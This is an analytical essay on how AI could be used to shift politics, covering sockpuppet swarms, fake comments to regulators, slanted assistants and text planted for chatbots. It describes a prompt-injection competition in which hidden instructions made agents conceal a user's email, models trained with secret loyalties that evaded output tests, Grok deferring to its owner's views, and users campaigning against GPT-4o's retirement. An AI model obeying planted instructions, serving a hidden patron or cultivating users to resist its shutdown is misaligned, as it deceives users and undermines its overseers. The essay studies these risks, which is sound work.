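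The experiment gives some support to the idea that a principal can benefit from an audience's trust in an intermediary. About 20% of the mostly apolitical creators' videos were political, compared with 77% of the political creators' videos, yet both groups had similar effects on participants' policy views. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and the effects were largest among those who felt most connected to their creators. However, the researchers did not randomly assign that feeling of connection, so some people may have felt connected to a creator because they liked the message.

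Participants were paid to watch, so the study didn't test whether a campaign could reach them, and its results may look better than a real campaign's would. Chmel and colleagues argue that the results instead understate the effect, because people feel closer to creators they have chosen themselves. Both points seem right, since a real campaign would reach a smaller share of its intended audience but might have more effect on those who watched. The paper also mentions an earlier month-long experiment with college students that found no change in attitudes.

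A rough calculation shows why a principal would prefer intermediaries with large followings. Participants watched about 55 to 75 videos from their five creators. For the mostly apolitical creators, perhaps a fifth of those were political, or 11 to 15 videos. If those political videos moved a viewer by 3 points in total, each one moved the viewer by about a quarter of a point. A video with 100,000 attentive viewers would then produce 25,000 points of movement, as much as about 1,900 of the AI conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues ran on UK policy. Someone whose post reached 100 friends would produce 25 points, as much as about two conversations. The calculation mixes different measures and uses the more favourable comparison group, but the difference between the two intermediaries is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were far off.

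### People who campaigned to keep a chatbot

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested and the company brought the model back, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Some of the users also organised collective action.

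Many of them were grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a close friend and cried all morning over losing it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This looks like a mild version of a scenario Barnes imagined in 2021, in which companion bots turn people against regulation by making them feel sorry for the bot.

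The GPT-4o protest is weak evidence that an AI can recruit unpaid advocates, partly because the protesters had other reasons to act. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that many users had built GPT-4o into their work and that losing the choice of model helped to turn complaints into protest. There is little sign that GPT-4o tried to win supporters. The users were defending their own access to a product, much as people campaign to save a bus route they use, and they might not have campaigned over a tax on data centres.

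The protest also worked against OpenAI, because people who loved the model criticized the company for wanting to replace it. A company therefore cannot assume that affection for its chatbot will turn into support for its politics. An AI seeking influence for itself would be in a better position, although these users delayed the replacement by only about six months.

Still, large numbers of unpaid posts appeared in public, whereas many of the people whom AI had convinced of a conspiracy theory were unwilling to post about it. Attachment to an AI may get people to speak up more than being convinced by one does. In an online discussion of AI persuasion, one commenter imagined a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that gathered a group of talented people to win over politicians and discredit its critics. But the commenter noted that the young technical professionals who would be most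 useful seemed unusually resistant to such attachment.

### Messengers who edit, defect and talk

Intermediaries can change the message they are asked to pass on. Creators adapt it to suit their followers, and the followers respond. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares influencers with large audiences to people who bring a community together and work out with it what is true. After arguing about the data-centre tax with the members, the union official might decide that the company should pay the tax and promise jobs as well. Intermediaries can also accept a better offer from someone else, change their minds or disclose the approach to a journalist.

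The usual reply is that a leading actor can try many intermediaries at once, much as it could back several proxies. Their edits then matter less, because the actor only needs the messages to favor it on average. Small accounts may even be good value for money. Ó Cearúil, Pereda and colleagues (2023), in *VoteLab Influencer Report*, found that Instagram influencers with fewer than 30,000 followers got more engagement per follower than larger ones.

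Some campaigns already work like this. The Daily Wire's *Your Favorite Internet Personalities May Be Bought And Paid For By Politicians*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes agencies that pay small creators to make many posts that look spontaneous. One woman living in Missouri posted videos complaining about the cost of living in Michigan and, the next day, in Wisconsin. No federal law requires influencers to disclose payments from political campaigns.

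Numbers help less if the relationship is what makes a messenger effective. Nathaniel Lubin, who co-wrote the creator experiment, says in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Most Powerful Politics Influencers Barely Post About Politics* (2025) that working with creators is more like organising than like buying advertisements at the last minute. An AI could maintain far more relationships than a human organiser, so a lead in AI might matter here, but the creator experiment did not test this.

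Approaching more people also makes it more likely that someone will reveal the operation. If each of 500 paid recruits has an independent 1% chance of going public, the chance that at least one will is over 99%. The actor could limit the damage by using a different front for each group. The Tenet commentators all worked for one company, so a single indictment exposed the whole arrangement.

The risk is much lower with people who sincerely believe what they are saying. Someone an assistant has convinced about the tax has no payment to reveal and may not remember where the argument came from. But the actor cannot tell such people what to say or when to say it, and if the posts in the conspiracy study are representative, many of them will say nothing.

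## Invented citizens and false public support

A leading political actor that can't get enough real people to speak up for it can invent supporters, a practice called *astroturfing*. The name comes from a brand of artificial grass, because the practice imitates a grassroots movement. Online, it usually relies on *sockpuppets*, accounts that someone runs under false identities.

A single anonymous post against the data-centre tax gives readers an argument to judge. Four hundred such posts from one office also lead them to believe, falsely, that hundreds of people in the region have independently decided to oppose the tax. Many of the accounts don't need to make an argument and can just agree with each other. By contrast, the invented identities in the Zurich Reddit experiment mostly lent authority to individual comments.

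Organised support can be genuine. If a company asks its customers to write to the council and supplies a draft, the council hears from real people who agree with the company, though perhaps not strongly. The campaign becomes astroturfing when the people do not exist or never agreed to send anything. Many cases are doubtful because people sometimes consent only by ticking a box on a website when they enter a draw for a gift card.

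### Readers, rankings and officials

A false crowd can influence readers through conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched another in length, in a room where everyone else was secretly working for Asch. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time, although people judging alone almost never made the mistake. Conformity fell sharply when just one other person gave the right answer. Political arguments nearly always have real people on the other side, so an astroturfer can rarely create the unanimity that Asch's participants faced.

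Following a crowd can also be sensible. If many people reach the same conclusion separately, that is some evidence for it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out that this reasoning depends on the judgements being independent. A reader who mistakes one person's 300 accounts for 300 people will give that person's opinion far too much weight.

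Even one false sign of approval can attract more. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave random comments on a social news site an upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote such a comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect because other readers corrected it. The experiment measured ratings of comments, not opinions about policy, so it shows that people follow each other's approval but not that they change their politics.

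Fake accounts can also help a post spread without influencing any reader directly. Social networks choose what to show people partly by how many others have liked, shared or answered it. An operator who uses fake accounts to add likes, shares and replies can get a post in front of real people who would not otherwise have seen it, though the post still has to persuade them.

Many officials treat letters and comments as a rough opinion poll, and even real letters can mislead them. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that American state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they were, perhaps partly because conservatives contacted them more. An astroturfer can cause the same kind of mistake without changing any citizen's mind.

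Small decisions are the easiest to distort. Suppose a council member receives 40 genuine emails about the data-centre tax, of which 30 are in favour. If someone adds 120 fake emails against it, the share in favour falls from 75% to 19%. Doing the same to a national consultation with 20,000 genuine replies would take 60,000 fakes and be much more likely to prompt an investigation.

### What AI changes

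Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI *swarm* as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents have persistent identities and memories, and they coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

The most obvious change is that a language model can write a different post for every fake account at almost no cost. Older operations had to pay people to write posts, or use software that repeated the same few lines, which made the accounts easy to find. Detection has generally depended on finding accounts that behave too similarly to be a coincidence, so varied wording, realistic slang and irregular posting times all make it harder.

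An AI agent with memory can keep up the same invented identity for years. A sockpuppet that has discussed local football and school closures for two years looks much more like a neighbour than an account that appeared last week, and it can build up followers before its operator needs them. Schroeder and colleagues worry that such agents could settle into a community and gradually shift what its members talk about, which would be expensive and tedious for human operators to do.

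Better coordination would let an operator learn from thousands of accounts at once. If one version of an argument got more replies, every agent could start using a variation of it. The agents could also direct abuse that looks spontaneous at one critic until the critic stopped posting. Critics targeted this way might withdraw from public life before anyone established that the abuse came from one source.

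Much of this was a forecast in 2025, but parts have since happened. The Jerusalem Post article *NYT* summarises a New York Times investigation from September 2026, in which US officials described AI agents handling every stage of online influence campaigns. Groups in China and Iran, along with two private Israeli firms, had used Chinese open-source models to create networks of fake accounts, fill in their profiles and post from them.

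One of the firms, IntelEye, used about 1,000 accounts to comment on Israeli politics before an election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Its co-founder says this was defensive research and that the company does not run influence campaigns. He also says the agents' comments were not very successful, though he has an interest in playing down their effect.

IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked. AI has made writing nearly free, but an operator still needs accounts that a platform will accept and real people will notice. A leading actor with a better language model has no obvious advantage in getting such accounts, unless its agents are also better at passing the platforms' checks or it owns a platform.

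### Russia's accounts in 2016

The most careful measurement of a fake crowd's effect on voters predates modern AI. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues studied about 1,500 Americans who had answered surveys during the campaign and let the researchers link their Twitter accounts. The researchers compared how many of the Russian posts each person might have seen with how that person's answers changed.

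A study of Russian influence accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election found no meaningful relationship between exposure to their posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

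This is good evidence that the Twitter accounts did not swing many votes, but the study was not a randomised experiment, and its sample was too small to rule out a slight effect. It also did not cover Facebook or Russia's separate theft and publication of Democratic Party emails. Schroeder and colleagues say the agency also wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty. They think AI could remove some limits on human operators, such as their cost and how slowly they can try new messages.

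AI would help less with uneven exposure, because more posts have little effect if they keep reaching the same committed supporters. To do better than the Russian accounts, an AI swarm would still have to reach undecided people.

### What OpenAI has caught

OpenAI publishes reports on people who misuse ChatGPT, including for covert influence operations. To judge how far an operation got, it uses the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 before joining the company. The scale has six categories:

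| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further on any of them |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream news coverage |
| 5 | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent figures |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

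The scale measures spread, not persuasion. A post could reach Category 5 because a celebrity found it funny, without changing anyone's opinion.

OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, covered two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by a commercial company in Israel. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation's impact from 1 to 6. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Some even published the model's refusals by mistake.

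Later reports describe more operations but the same kind of result. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had disrupted more than 40 networks, including scammers and hackers, and found them repeatedly adding AI to methods they already used.

One operation addressed almost the same issue as the data-centre example, but from the opposite side. OpenAI found accounts of Chinese origin posting against the construction of American data centres, playing on existing worries about energy prices and local impacts. It found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity. In August 2026, X reported that 200 of about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts had posted against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

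OpenAI and X's parent company both build data centres, so both gain if the public associates opposition to data centres with China. The findings may well be right, and OpenAI itself says the public concerns are real. But a company could use a true report about 200 bots to dismiss thousands of residents who object to a data centre near their homes. A badly run astroturfing campaign could even help its opponents by giving them a reason to call the cause's genuine supporters fake.

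OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation, in which fake accounts posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants encouraged an influencer's content criticising the United States. OpenAI considered this a new tactic. The influencer needed no payment or instructions, and could sincerely have believed that the audience wanted more. A few dozen admiring accounts might be a cheap way for whoever runs such an operation to get a trusted person to talk more often about a subject it wants discussed, but the report gives no evidence that this worked here.

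### The accounts that took Nvidia's side

The US government limits which advanced AI chips American companies may sell to China, and Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, wants to sell more of them there. In November 2026, Model Republic's investigation *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described more than 400 apparent sockpuppets that had generally taken Nvidia's side since November 2025. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for more accountability from AI companies.

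The accounts posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They posed as ordinary people, including day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil artist. About 80% appeared on X as American, but X warned that the location might be wrong for nearly all of them. The accounts attacked export controls, played down chip smuggling and dismissed concerns about AI safety. Dozens of them defended Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, when a scandal over his private life broke in early November 2026.

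Many of the posts insulted particular people. Dozens of accounts sent more than 100 replies to Chris McGuire, a former official and a leading advocate of export controls. That is about two a week over a year, which is unpleasant but not a large volume. Six accounts defended Huang in nearly the same words, which a competent operator with a language model could easily have avoided.

There is stronger evidence about who ran the accounts than about who paid for them. Model Republic traces them to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business. *Jensen's affair with a woman suspected of spying for China* (Mark, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that an Israeli newspaper had earlier linked some of the accounts to a public relations firm called Koios. The network seems to have worked for several clients over the years, and it supports one side in Sudan's civil war. It therefore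 looks as if the network was for hire, which makes a link to the Israeli state harder to infer.

Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had only recently become aware of the accounts and could not identify their source. The public evidence does not show that Nvidia paid for them. An investor, a customer or an enthusiastic ally could have had a similar motive. Firms that sell such services make it hard to identify the client, even when investigators know who ran the operation. Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026) describes another Israeli influence-for-hire company, BlackCore, which trained Angolan government employees and had them launch an influence operation under supervision.

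In December 2025, a few weeks after the accounts took up the subject, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. However, Huang had been lobbying the President in person for months, which is a far more likely explanation than the accounts' posts on X. The accounts also posted in Huang's defence, but he resigned within days.

### Letters to state legislators

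Operations aimed at the public have to reach thousands of people who are not looking for their messages, while officials have staff whose job is to read the letters they receive.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI-written letters could pass as human-written. In 2020 they sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators on six issues, including gun control, health care and taxes. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, a language model far weaker than current ones, wrote the others. All of them appeared to come from concerned citizens.

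Legislators' offices replied to 17.3% of the human-written letters and 15.4% of the AI-written ones. A sender using GPT-3 would have needed about 12% more letters to get the same number of replies, and generating them would have taken little extra work. On three of the six issues, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Some legislators said afterwards that they could spot a fake from the name alone because their districts were so small.

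None of the letters came from a real constituent with a real concern, so the experiment shows that AI can replace people who write fake letters, but not how fake letters compare with genuine ones. It also does not show whether any legislator changed a vote, since a reply may just mean that an assistant sent a polite form letter.

In a Michigan experiment that Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole reported in 2015, real constituents telephoned randomly chosen state legislators to support a bill against bullying in schools. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. Fake contacts might have a similar effect if they seemed equally genuine, at least on bills that few other people care about. That is an inference from two separate experiments, and telephone calls from real people are harder to fake than emails were in 2020.

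AI systems can now write as well as most constituents and hold phone conversations. Legislators have presumably become warier too. An office that expects fake letters can check names against the voter roll or ask senders to visit. It can also ignore letters altogether, which protects the legislator from astroturfing but leaves real constituents unheard.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its *net neutrality* rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking some websites or favouring others. The agency received more than 22 million comments on the proposal. In 2021 the New York Attorney General concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

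Both sides had fake supporters. Internet providers funded a campaign for repeal, which spent $4.2 million on 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. The campaign's contractors were supposed to offer real people rewards for taking part, but nearly all the contractors made up people's consent or copied names from old lists. The investigation did not find that the providers knew about the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names. An unknown source sent another 1.6 million.

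The wording helped expose some of the fakes. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, found about 1.3 million comments supporting repeal that came from one template with synonyms swapped. A language model would have left no such pattern and would have been much cheaper. A 150-word comment is about 200 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. At $10 per million tokens, 8.5 million different comments would cost about $17,000.

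The commission repealed the rules in December 2017 by three votes to two, along party lines. The comments do not seem to have changed the result, because the chairman had announced his intentions before most of them arrived. Genuine opinion does not seem to have changed it either. A Stanford study of about 800,000 comments with unique wording, which were much more likely to be real, found that 99.7% opposed repeal.

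According to the Attorney General, the organisers of the providers' campaign thought a large number of comments would give the chairman cover for a decision he already wanted to make. When an official already agrees with an astroturfing campaign, it deceives only the people watching, and the apparent public support can make the official's decision easier to defend.

### AI-written comments to regulators

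Language models soon made the templates unnecessary. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid health programme. He submitted them through a federal website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments. People he asked to tell the generated comments from human ones did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew his comments, so they could not affect the decision.

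The most worrying case is from June 2025, when the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District considered rules to discourage new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, received more than 20,000 comments against the rules. News reports later traced these to a campaign that used CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to help people write to officials. When the agency's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not sent anything.

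The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, so the decision would have been reversed if two members had switched sides. Most of the board's members are local elected officials, who have more reason than a federal agency to care how many people support or oppose a rule. But they also had other reasons to vote no, such as the cost to homeowners, and industry groups had lobbied them by conventional means.

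Nobody knows how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. Three denials in a small sample show that something went wrong, but they are too few to estimate the number. Some of the senders may have agreed to let the platform write for them, which would make their comments no more fake than a form letter. The AI-written comments, some of them apparently sent in the names of people who knew nothing about them, preceded a close decision that went the way their organisers wanted. This case comes closer than any other here to showing that invented support changed a policy.

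### Whether the successes would be visible

Tadepalli uses cases like OpenAI's to argue that AI persuasion has so far failed in the real world. Campaigns and intelligence agencies have had persuasive AI for some time, yet their operations have found hardly any audience. Tadepalli asks, about the accounts that supported Nvidia, whether a clever line from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind.

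Probably very few people have been persuaded by one line from an anonymous account. That is a good objection to the idea that AI could persuade people through anonymous posts, but a weaker one to fake crowds, because astroturfing works by misleading readers or officials about how many people hold a view. Both methods face the problem that most operations get no engagement, since even a fake crowd has to be seen to mislead anyone.

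In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls an analysis of foreign networks that Twitter had removed around the time Elon Musk bought the company. In that data, 592,333 tweets had no likes, although one tweet got more than 31,000 engagements and an Iranian network attracted some attention.

Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a Russian operation before the 2026 US midterm elections that used more than 50 fake personas and over 1,000 accounts to amplify them. The amplifiers produced an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three days, about 3,000 for each persona's single post. They added no text to the quote-posts and inserted them into busy conversations under posts by politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. The posts still drew little authentic engagement, and by 10 October X had removed about three quarters of the quote-posts by suspending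 accounts.

People who worry about astroturfing reply that investigators mostly catch the clumsy operations. Suppose 10 out of 100 operations succeed, and investigators find half of the failures but only one in ten of the successes. They will find 45 failures and one success, and conclude that about 2% of operations work when the true figure is 10%.

Some operations probably escape notice. A chatbot company can examine only what people do with its own models, and the operators in the New York Times investigation used models they could download and run themselves. Even when a company sees part of an operation, most of it may happen elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about a much larger covert effort, which OpenAI learned about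 only because of those requests.

A leading actor would have a further advantage because it would run its own model and could decide what to log and whom to tell. Social media companies could still notice the accounts, but outside researchers now see less of what the companies find. According to DiResta, Twitter used to remove a network of accounts and then give the data to independent researchers, but it stopped soon after Musk took over.

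Very large operations have stayed hard to measure for years. In 2017 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that Chinese government employees write about 448 million social media posts a year while posing as ordinary citizens. The posts mostly praise the government and change the subject rather than argue with critics. The researchers could make this estimate only because someone had leaked the emails of one local propaganda office.

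But the selection could also work the other way, because an operation that reaches a big audience gives journalists, rivals and platforms more to look at and may be more likely to be discovered. Companies also have some reason to publish their most alarming cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its examples are the most notable and novel the company has identified, not typical ones. If even the most alarming published cases mostly involve accounts with no readers, that is some evidence that operations with large audiences are uncommon.

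Cyabra, a company that sells detection services, estimated that inauthentic accounts wrote 18.7% of the Election Day posts on X about five races in the 2026 midterms, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Inauthentic social media activity sought to sow distrust in midterms, report finds*. Even if the figure is right, it measures how much the accounts posted, not how many people read or believed the posts. DiResta (2026) similarly writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of influence campaigns, but that it remains in question whether the campaigns move public opinion.

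The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate attempts to influence voters from attempts to influence officials. It would be hard to change the views of millions of voters through fake accounts without anyone noticing, and there is fairly strong evidence that such attempts usually fail. But a few hundred fake letters to a planning committee would leave hardly any trace, and nobody routinely looks for them. Because the letters would never spread from one community to another, they would also rank low on the Breakout Scale unless someone discovered that they had changed a decision, which would put them in Category 6.

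Fake support can also be discovered too late to change the decision. In 2018 the New Orleans city council approved a gas power plant for the utility Entergy by six votes to one, after meetings at which many people in matching T-shirts had supported it. Reporters then found that some of them were actors, paid about $60 to attend or $200 to speak. Entergy blamed a subcontractor and said it had not known about the payments. Given the margin, the council might have approved the plant without the actors. It fined the company $5 million but let the approval stand, and Entergy built the plant.

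## Political slant in assistants used by the public

Invented citizens have to compete for attention with everything else people might read. An AI assistant gets attention more easily because its users ask it questions and usually read the answers. A leading actor that owned a popular assistant could slant some of those answers instead of inventing citizens.

*Embedded advice* comes from a tool people use for other purposes. Examples include the AI summary above a list of search results and an email program's suggestion for finishing a sentence. A chatbot on a campaign's website doesn't count, since visitors know it is there to win them over.

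People can end up using such a tool for politics with little planning. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter who knew little about the dozens of local contests on her ballot. Partly on a whim, she photographed it and turned to Claude, Anthropic's assistant. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, reports that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask. About 65% say they at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results.

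### Why people may trust a tool whose owner they distrust

An assistant that has been reliable on everyday tasks can win trust on politics too, whatever its users think of the company. Even a suspicious user would struggle to catch an occasional slanted answer. If the company slanted one answer in a thousand, someone who carefully checked 500 random answers would still have about a 61% chance of finding no slanted ones. Ignoring all the assistant's answers would protect this person from the slanted ones, but they would lose a useful tool.

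But people can trust an adviser without following its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people. Most of them decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, and the rest acted as advisers. Before deciding, people discussed the choice with ChatGPT, a human adviser or nobody, and those with an adviser knew which kind they had. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but neither kind of advice changed how much people gave.

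Distrust can weaken an assistant's influence too. Warnings about political bias made ChatGPT somewhat less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, but few users read such a warning before asking a question.

### How slant gets into an answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether their region should tax data centres. The assistant could mention the construction jobs at risk and leave out the money the tax would raise for schools. Every statement in the answer might be true, so a fact-check would find no errors.

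The assistant could also give all the facts but frame them to favour one side. It might call the tax "a penalty on investment" or "a contribution to public services". The same value can be used to argue for either side. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, an experiment on defence spending, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instructed two chatbots to appeal to financial prudence without naming it. One used it to argue for cutting the military budget and the other for raising it.

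Some slant becomes visible only when we compare the answers different people get. A resident who asks for help with a speech against the tax might get three polished pages, while one who supports the tax gets a short outline and a reminder that the issue is complicated. Neither sees the other's answer. The Center for AI Safety's *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes a 2026 benchmark that measures whether a model is equally helpful to opposite political sides and whether it uses the same kind of rhetoric about them. The researchers found significant biases in leading models that were hard to detect in any one conversation.

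They also trained models to be more consistent, and found that they had to train for helpfulness and rhetoric together. A model trained only to use even-handed rhetoric could offer a "balanced perspective" that made no concrete claims, while one trained only to be equally helpful could write exaggerated, manipulative arguments for every side. Consistency is also a limited standard, because the evidence on some questions favours one side, and an assistant that treated both sides alike would mislead its users.

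A writing tool can influence people without giving an opinion. If someone writing a letter types "The proposed tax would", the tool might suggest "drive employers away". The user can reject the suggestion, but accepting it is less work than thinking of another ending, and the letter goes out under the user's name.

An assistant that searches the web has to choose a few pages to read and cite, and a social network has to decide which posts appear at the top. The owner of either can use this ranking to favour one side without writing anything, and the user will probably credit or blame whoever wrote the pages or posts.

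### Slant that nobody intended

A slanted answer is weak evidence that anyone slanted the assistant on purpose, because models learn from text in which some opinions are more common than others, and from ratings by people who have their own opinions. Features that companies add for convenience can also produce slant, as CITP found just before the 2026 US midterm elections.

The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted the same political questions through each person's account, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. AI judges from two companies then rated the answers, without information about which ones had used memory, on a scale from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

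In the preliminary analysis, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations when memory was on. Two answers to the same question also differed by about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale when only one of them had used memory. ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

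This slant is small and would not help a leading actor much, since it favours the user's own party, whether Democratic or Republican. An owner who wanted a particular result would have to push everyone the same way. Comparing responses with memory on and off would not show such a push if it was equally strong in both, because it would cancel out.

Accidental slant also seems to persuade less than deliberate advocacy. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared conversations in which a model was instructed to argue for a side with conversations in which it only gave information. Together, the conversations made people 3.5 percentage points more likely to take the model's side. The effect was large when the model was instructed to argue and negligible when it only informed. The second result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided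 in advance would matter. A leading actor therefore can't expect much influence from its model's accidental leanings, and would probably have to instruct or train the model to persuade.

### Text planted for models to read

People outside the company can slant an assistant by publishing text for it to find. A developer may train a model on the text, which could then affect answers for as long as the model is in use. More simply, the assistant may find the text when it searches the web for an answer. The text can then influence the answer even if few people read it, as long as it looks relevant and the assistant has few better sources.

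The Pravda network is the best-known suspected case. Its roughly 150 websites republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. They published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had very few visitors. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots with false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

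Maxim Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test later that year and found much less of a problem. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to note that a claim was disputed. These references mostly appeared on topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered, which suggests that planted text mainly influences answers when there are few other sources. NewsGuard had tested claims the network was already pushing, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users meet propaganda.

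Information about local elections has many gaps. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a website designed to influence chatbots' answers about the US midterms. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, controlled the site and built it with AI. When the Post asked chatbots about the election, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief as well.

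These figures are the shares of answers that cited the site. They don't measure how many answers were slanted or whether anyone voted differently. Still, one person with no AI company and no reputation was able to get the site cited by several competing assistants. This weakens the case that a leading actor has a special advantage here, although an assistant's owner can also decide which outside sources it relies on.

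Planted text can contain instructions as well as claims. In a competition run by Gray Swan AI, attackers hid text in material that AI agents would read, trying to make the agents do something harmful without the user noticing. One goal was to hide an important financial email from the user. The Center for AI Safety reports that about 8,600 of some 272,000 attempts (3%) succeeded, and that every leading model in the test failed at least once. The competition did not test political slant, but an instruction to leave out one side's arguments would presumably be no harder to hide.

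### Grok and its owner

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest case of an assistant whose answers reflected its owner's views. Musk also owns the social network X, where many people use Grok.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about baseball. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

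When xAI released Grok 4 in July, users asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and saw it search X for Musk's posts on the subject. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and could find no instruction telling Grok to do this. xAI said that, when asked for its opinion, Grok reasoned that it was an xAI product and looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis.

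If the explanation is right, the slant in July arose because Grok had inferred whom it ought to agree with, not because of an order or an ordinary accident of the training data. A capable model might serve a company's interests without being instructed to, if it can identify the company as its maker and treats loyalty as part of its job.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. As an example, it cites a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That model was Grok, and its search was hardly secret, because users could see it on the screen. The paper also says that researchers have already trained openly available models to have loyalties that tests of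 their outputs failed to find.

Musk has also changed Grok openly. In July 2025, Grok's reply to a user named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low fertility. The New York Times later tested successive versions on 41 political questions and found that by July the company's changes had moved answers to the right on more than half of them and to the left on some others. An owner can therefore change an assistant's political slant within a day. The blunter changes to Grok were easy to notice, partly because so many people were watching Musk.

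### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

None of these cases shows whether a slanted assistant changes its users' minds. The most direct test is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and followed them for eight weeks.

One group used a chatbot that the researchers had built to secretly argue against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. In the data-centre example, such a chatbot might argue its case when someone asked why electricity bills were rising, but not when someone asked for a lasagne recipe. A second group used the same kind of chatbot without the hidden purpose. A third group used this ordinary chatbot too, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

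| Persuasion | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in the share choosing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
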